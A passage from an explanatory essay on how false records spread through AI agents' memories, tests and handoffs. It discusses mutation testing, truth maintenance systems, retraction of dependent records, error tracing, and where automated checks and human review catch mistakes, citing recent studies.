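Shafin, Rafi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation*, built a chain of agents with this separation. The developer worked from a design document based on a requirements document, while the tester worked from the user's original request. Compared with a single prompt, the whole chain solved roughly 38 to 40 per cent fewer tasks with two older models and 9.5 per cent more with a third. These results don't isolate the effect of giving the tester the original request. The tester also revised its test cases after feedback from the architect and the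 developer, which could have introduced their misreadings into the tests.

**Examples confirmed by a person.** An agent could ask the shop owner, "A customer orders a lamp on 1 March, receives it on 11 March and asks for a refund on 5 April. Do you pay?" The owner can answer without reading any code, and a "yes" would contradict the program. Of the four remedies, only this one gets the expected answer from somebody who knows what the shop intended.

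The question has to include the delivery date. If the agent asked only about a lamp bought on 1 March, the owner might assume it had arrived a day or two later and agree that the shop should refuse. An agent working from the wrong requirement could easily leave the delivery date out. A person also has to choose examples with some care because each one settles only a few cases.

The work may be manageable for small functions. Haeri and Ghelichi estimate that a person would have needed to add or correct only five rules across their eight functions to make up for the gaps in Sonnet's first list. But they already knew which rules mattered, and they didn't test whether busy clients would answer such questions correctly.

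**Mutation testing** measures how well a set of tests detects small faults. A tool or a model makes many copies of a program, each with one deliberate fault, and counts how many fail at least one test. One copy of the refund function might allow 31 days instead of 30. The lamp test wouldn't catch this, because 35 days is too late under both limits. The agent would then improve the tests by adding cases for orders bought 30 and 31 days ago. But all the expected answers would still be based on days counted from purchase, so the tests could catch every faulty copy and still enforce the wrong rule.

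Haeri and Ghelichi found that tests written without the rules caught 95.9 per cent of the faulty copies, slightly more than the 93.9 per cent caught by tests written from the rules. On the duration function, the tests written without the rules did better partly because they wrongly expected "1h 0m 0s", which made more of the faulty copies fail but would also have made the correct program fail.

Mutation testing is still a good way to find gaps. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) asked agents to write tests for 165 applications from detailed specifications. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, wrote tests that were 96 per cent valid, meaning that they passed on the reference program, but they caught only 55.5 per cent of the faults deliberately added to the programs. Many of the agents' tests covered the main features but missed particular combinations of inputs.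 For example, one set of tests gave a search command only one file, so it missed a fault that made the command ignore a second file.

The researchers aligned even this benchmark's specifications, reference tests and faulty copies with existing programs, so all three can inherit the same bugs from those programs.

**A different model as tester.** A second model's tests may catch faults that the first model's tests miss. Egashira and colleagues combined the tests of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude's tests alone caught 54 per cent of the faults, and the three sets together caught 59 per cent.

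Judging by the models' separate scores, the combined figure would have been roughly 82 per cent if they had missed faults independently. The extra models added far less than that, so the three mostly missed the same faults, much as Knight and Leveson's programs tended to fail on the same inputs. This doesn't prove that the models share blind spots, because some faults may just be hard to catch.

Choosing a tester from another company may not matter much either. In one of Haeri and Ghelichi's experiments, six models tested the 30 faulty programs that Claude models had written. Without any rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught all of them, Claude Opus 4.8 caught half, and the four OpenAI models caught between 73 and 93 per cent, so the best and worst testers were both Claude models.

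A different model given the same wrong requirement would write much the same lamp test. For the refund error, changing what the tester reads would help more than changing the model.

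## Finding a wrong record and withdrawing what was built on it

Suppose the shop owner notices the wrong refund rule, and an agent corrects the requirement. The user story, the code and the lamp test still follow the old rule, and some of the agents' notes may too. Correcting or deleting a false record doesn't fix the other records that were based on it, and those records may not mention it.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested what happens after a source becomes invalid. When systems left the records derived from it in place, exposure to invalidated memories was between 69.8 and 94.3 per cent. Their method withdrew the derived records, then rebuilt and checked them before making them available again. This reduced exposure to zero, but only because the method had complete information about which records came from which.

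Many memory systems don't record which evidence a conclusion is based on. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) compares several systems, including Mem0, A-MEM, Generative Agents and Zep. Of these four, only Generative Agents links conclusions to their evidence, and none identifies what else depended on a withdrawn record. Identifying what else depended on it is the main part of *retraction*, which means withdrawing a record together with the conclusions that depend on it.

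### Storing the reasons for each belief

Programs that can do this are much older than language models. A *truth maintenance system* stores the reasons for each belief and withdraws any belief that loses its support. Jon Doyle described one in 1979, and Johan de Kleer published a different version in 1986.

In Doyle's version, a belief can have several reasons, and each reason can rest on several other beliefs. A reason holds if all the beliefs it rests on have support. A belief has support if at least one of its reasons holds.

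Take the agent that blamed a program's timeouts on the cache after reading one log, and suppose it now has six records:

| Record | Reasons | After the agent withdraws record 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The cache is causing the timeouts. | One log | Withdrawn |
| 2. The cache needs more memory. | Record 1 | Withdrawn |
| 3. The database is working properly. | Record 1 | Withdrawn |
| 4. The database repair can wait until July. | Record 3 | Withdrawn |
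| 5. The hosting company will retire this server in May. | The company's email | Kept |
| 6. We need a new server. | Record 2, or record 5 | Kept |

The agent then reads a second log and finds that the timeouts continued while the cache was off, so it withdraws record 1. Records 2 and 3 had no other support, so the agent withdraws them too, along with record 4, which depended on record 3. Record 6 loses one of its two reasons, but the hosting company is still retiring the server, so the agent keeps the record.

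A withdrawn record may still be true. The database may be working properly, but the agent no longer has a reason to think so and should check. If it had deleted only record 1, it would still plan to put off a repair that might stop the timeouts.

The system also has to reject circular reasons. Suppose the agent had listed record 2 as a second reason for record 1, because a cache short of memory might well cause timeouts. Once the first log no longer counted, the two records would support only each other. A system that accepted circular support would keep both, so every chain of reasons has to end in something outside the agent's own conclusions, such as a log or an email.

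De Kleer's version labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that would be enough to support it. Record 4 has one set, which contains the agent's reading of the first log. Record 6 has two, one with that reading and one with the email. An agent that doubts the log can therefore see which records would lose all their support before it withdraws anything.

### What carries over to free text

An agent can store reasons in the same way and trace them with an ordinary graph search. Building a correct graph is harder. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a truth maintenance system for memories in ordinary language. A language model has to judge how new evidence affects old memories, and working out the links between memories is still an unsolved problem.

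One sentence can also contain claims that rest on different reasons. Suppose record 6 were "Move to a server with twice the memory in May." The date comes from the hosting company's email, but the reason for doubling the memory is the false theory about the cache. The agent should keep the date and withdraw only the part about memory. Storing each claim in its own record avoids this problem, but the agent then has more links to maintain.

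Two records can also be about the same subject without one depending on the other. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), discussing train travel later doesn't invalidate an existing itinerary, but changing the destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old one. TRACE first collects a broad set of possible conflicts, then checks each against the original observations before treating a memory as invalid.

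Rebuilding is also less reliable for an agent than for software build tools. *MemShift* (2026) points out that these tools benefit from invalidation because their rebuilds are deterministic. If an input changes, the tool rebuilds whatever depended on it and gets the one correct result. But a model that rewrites a withdrawn summary may make a new mistake. Source-first notes would help, since the agent could at least recompute some of the answers.

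An outdated record may still be the right answer to a question about the past, so PACMI keeps the old text and marks each record as active, needing verification, historical only or superseded. A comparison method that rewrote memories in place correctly answered only 42 per cent of questions about the past, while PACMI answered all of them correctly.

PACMI's test gives only weak evidence that following the links helps. Without that step, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six older memories, and the model nearly always saw the new evidence, so it could often notice the conflict without help. The researchers themselves had also supplied the links.

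The benefit was much larger in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In these simulations, an agent published items such as software libraries and remembered which ones had passed verification. A library passed only if everything it was built on passed. When somebody revoked a signing key, the announcement named only the key, even though the agent's old note that the library had passed was out of date.

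Tether stores what each verdict depends on and withdraws the verdict when that support fails. With Tether, the agent published 0.3 per cent of the items that had failed because of something they were built on, compared with 62 per cent when it used a memory of separate facts. The agent with Tether also made 37 per cent fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

These conditions suited Tether well because the user usually mentioned what an item was built on in the same message that asked the agent to verify it, and the agent could rerun the verification tool whenever Tether withdrew a verdict. When the two pieces of information arrived in separate sessions, the agent published 9.4 to 22.1 per cent of the failing items, depending on which came first. The cause was missing links, as the agent published 40 of 81 failing items where a link was missing and 1 of 370 where the chain of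 links was complete.

A single unrecorded link is enough to stop a retraction. If an agent records each link with probability p, independently of the others, a retraction reaches a record k links away with probability p^k. For p = 0.95 and three links, that is about 86 per cent.

A wrong record can also have consequences outside the agent's memory. *MemTX* (2026) gives the example of a false belief that a customer is eligible for a refund. The system can revoke the belief and withdraw a summary based on it, but if the agent has already paid the refund, the system can only flag the payment for somebody to deal with.

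### When the user repeats the error

A false statement can also return through the user, even if the assistant never saved it. For example, if an assistant wrongly tells a user that her train leaves at nine, she may repeat the error by asking which cafés near the station open early enough for a nine o'clock train.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, separated these two paths using 15-turn conversations in which a second model played the user. For the third turn, they wrote a correct reply and a false one that differed in a single fact. They then ran all four combinations of which reply was used to update the memory and which was shown to the simulated user.

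Let Y be how often the error appears later. The first letter after Y refers to the reply used for the memory and the second to the reply shown to the user, with c for correct and e for error:

memory-update effect = Y_ec − Y_cc

question-feedback effect = Y_ce − Y_cc

interaction = Y_ee − Y_ec − Y_ce + Y_cc

If the interaction is zero, the effects of the two paths add up. If it is negative, the effects overlap, for example because one path alone is often enough to bring the error back.

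The memory path generally had the larger and longer-lasting effect, and the interaction was mostly negative or near zero. The error faded quickly in ordinary replies. For one of the two models, the combined effect fell from 58 percentage points after one turn to 4 after twelve. But direct questions about the fact could still bring out the error after it had disappeared from ordinary replies, so a few normal-looking answers are poor evidence that a memory contains no errors.

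The researchers also tested repairs made shortly after the error. The table shows how much more often the error appeared in answers to direct questions after these repairs than in answers from conversations that had never contained it.

| Repair | Remaining effect (percentage points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | – |
| Conversation only | 12.9 | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 | 70.2% |
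| Both | 0.3 | 98.3% |

The separate reductions add up to almost the same as the reduction from repairing both, so the two paths hardly overlapped here. Repairing only the memory left nearly a third of the effect, so an agent that withdraws a record should also tell the user, who may be relying on it.

The repair test used one model with 7 billion parameters and one memory design. The researchers could presumably restore a clean memory because they had also run each conversation without the error, but an agent would have to work out what its memory should have contained. They also left out conversations in which the error never got into the memory, so the results don't show how often errors get in.

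### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

People often notice a wrong answer without knowing which record caused it. Jiang and colleagues' MemDoctor traced failures to one of four stages, but a retraction requires knowing which specific record is wrong.

In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to trace each memory failure to the operation that caused it. They recorded the operations of four memory systems as a graph, including each operation's inputs and outputs. They defined the cause of a failure as the earliest faulty operation that, if corrected, would have led to the right answer, provided everything after it worked properly. They identified this operation by hand in 160 failures, then had a model try to find it by following the graph.

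GPT-5.4 named the right operation in 38 per cent of cases when it followed the graph. A version that searched the operations by keyword did so in 46 per cent, and a model given the whole log at once did so in 19 per cent. Following the graph took about four minutes and 1.9 million tokens per failure, while the keyword search took one minute and about a sixth as many tokens. An agent that automatically withdrew whatever either method identified would start in the wrong place more than half the time. Both methods also received the right answer to each question, which an agent often won't have.

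The diagnoses were more useful taken together than individually. When Deng and colleagues used them to choose which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, Mem0's score on a set of questions about long conversations rose from 59.1 to 66.7 per cent. Rewriting prompts without the diagnoses lowered the score to 44.7 per cent. The researchers still want a person to review the diagnoses before anyone changes a system because of them.

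### Where a check can act

A developer can check an agent's records at several points:

| When the check runs | What it can compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent saves a record | The record and its source | A false source, or a fact that changes later |
| When the agent reads a record | The record and the current state of its reasons | A reason that nobody recorded |
| When one agent or stage hands over to the next | The new text and the original request or evidence | An error in the original |
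| After somebody finds an error | The false record and everything linked to it | Actions the agent has already taken |

Checking a record is easiest before it is saved, because the source is usually still in the context and nothing has been built on the record yet. Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends such checks in *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* and warns against relying on a model's own estimate of its uncertainty. *MemTxn* (2026) saves only values that the source supports. Xiong and colleagues' experiments show that the quality of the check matters, since filtering by a language model helped their health-records agent but not their driving agent.

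**When reading.** Tether works at this point, and the evidence for it comes mainly from simulated conversations.

**At handoffs.** Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, tested CHARM, which checks the text that passes between the stages of a question-answering agent. It measures how far each stage departs from the documents retrieved at the start, whether the meaning shifts between stages, and whether confidence rises without good reason. Each measure gives a score between 0 and 1, and CHARM stops the agent if

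0.4 × evidence + 0.4 × shift + 0.2 × confidence ≥ 0.55

No single measure can reach this threshold, so at least two have to contribute.

In 1,500 runs with planted errors, CHARM caught 89.4 per cent of the errors within one stage of their introduction. Asking the agent to review its own final answer caught only 12.8 per cent, probably because the answer was consistent with the false text before it. Mishra also tried CHARM on 50 runs that had gone wrong without a planted error. It flagged 38, and in 34 of those the error had carried over from one stage to the next. These results are encouraging, but Mishra is the preprint's only author, used only GPT-4o as the agent, and set CHARM's thresholds on samples from the same datasets.

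A plan can also be checked at the handoff, before anyone carries it out. In *SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026), a plan for a software project has to meet a 95 per cent threshold on ten quality measures before agents start work, and the code has to pass a similar check afterwards. With both checks, defects fell from 0.34 to 0.20 per task and the share of tests that passed rose from 91.25 to 99.75 per cent. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from checking the plan.

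The two authors work at the company whose method they tested. They report aspects of plan quality such as how much of the task a plan covers and whether its steps depend on each other in a circle. These have little to do with whether the plan is based on true statements, so the refund plan could do well on both while still counting from the date of purchase.

When an agent makes an error, AWS recommends flagging every record the agent wrote during that session, so that the system re-checks each one before other agents use it. AWS also recommends that the system tell the other agents to discard context that may be affected. This approach would work even in stores that don't link records to each other, but it flags many sound records and misses wrong ones from earlier sessions.

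AWS reports no measurements of this advice. The closest evidence comes from the Tether experiments, where Wang, Wu and colleagues also tried withdrawing every older verdict after any failure. This was as safe as following the links but required 32 per cent more checks.

### What the checks cost

**False alarms.** CHARM wrongly stopped 5.3 per cent of error-free runs. At that rate, if only 5 per cent of runs contain an error, more than half of the alarms will be false. The test runs had five stages. If the same rate applied to every five stages of a 100-stage job, and false alarms were independent, about two thirds of error-free jobs would have at least one false alarm.

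**Extra computation.** CHARM's monitoring took about 0.2 seconds per stage and needed no extra calls to a large model. PACMI made 400 extra model calls during its test, compared with 100 for the method with the next most, mainly because it checked every question for outdated assumptions. On the 100 questions that contained such an assumption, PACMI got 3 wrong with the check and 50 without it.

A checker that reads the same false context as the writer may accept the error, as the critic in the Pokémon experiment apparently did. For high-stakes work, CHARM has an optional checker that runs on a different model. It receives only the original question and the claim, and looks up the answer in a separate reference collection. According to Mishra, it resolved 95.2 per cent of the errors it handled, using twice the computation. Its accuracy is limited by the quality of the reference collection.

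**Lost true records.** Tether withdrew 9.6 per cent of the verdicts that were still correct, because something the item was built on had a newer version. The agent could verify these again, so the mistake only added a check, but the agent had to repeat that check each time it read the record. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) warns that requiring proof for everything a record depends on can hold back useful updates.

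Whether to withdraw a doubtful record depends on what each mistake would cost. Let q be the chance that the record is false, H the harm from using it if it is false, and L the loss from withdrawing it if it is true. Withdrawing the record is the better choice if

q × H > (1 − q) × L

Suppose a record has a 20 per cent chance of being false, and using a false record would waste 50 steps. Keeping the record would then waste an average of 10 steps. If the agent could replace a true record in 5 steps, withdrawing it would waste an average of only 4, so the agent should withdraw it. If replacing it would take 20 steps, the average would be 16, so the agent should keep it. A label such as PACMI's "needs verification" is a useful compromise, provided that later steps act on it.

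### Where a person's review helps most

People can't read every record an agent writes, so the plan or requirement is a good place to start. A mistake is easier to spot there than in the code, and correcting it still takes little work.

The SPOQ experiments support this. When a person reviewed the plans, defects fell from 0.47 to 0.03 per task, and the test pass rate rose from 96.5 to 99.75 per cent. The cautions about the other SPOQ results apply here too. In addition, a test based on a wrong requirement can pass for the wrong reason.

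Review also makes sense just before an action that the agent can't undo, such as paying a refund. Inside a memory store, the links between records could show which ones are worth a person's review. In the timeout example, four of the other five records depend at least partly on record 1, so reading a second log to check it is a better use of ten minutes than asking whether the repair can wait until July. An agent that discards its lessons after each task leaves fewer such records to review.

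Reviewers can easily miss false statements that sound plausible. Without the source, a person can judge only whether the text makes sense, like the reviewer agent in Singh and Pawar's experiment. Most records are true, so somebody who has approved 100 sound notes in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully. The reviewer may also have learned the false statement from the agent, as the user did with the nine o'clock train.

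None of these studies measured how often people miss such errors, but Deng and colleagues found mistakes in all three public datasets they used, even though people had checked the data carefully.

It probably helps to show the reviewer each important record next to the passage it came from, such as the refund requirement next to the client's email.
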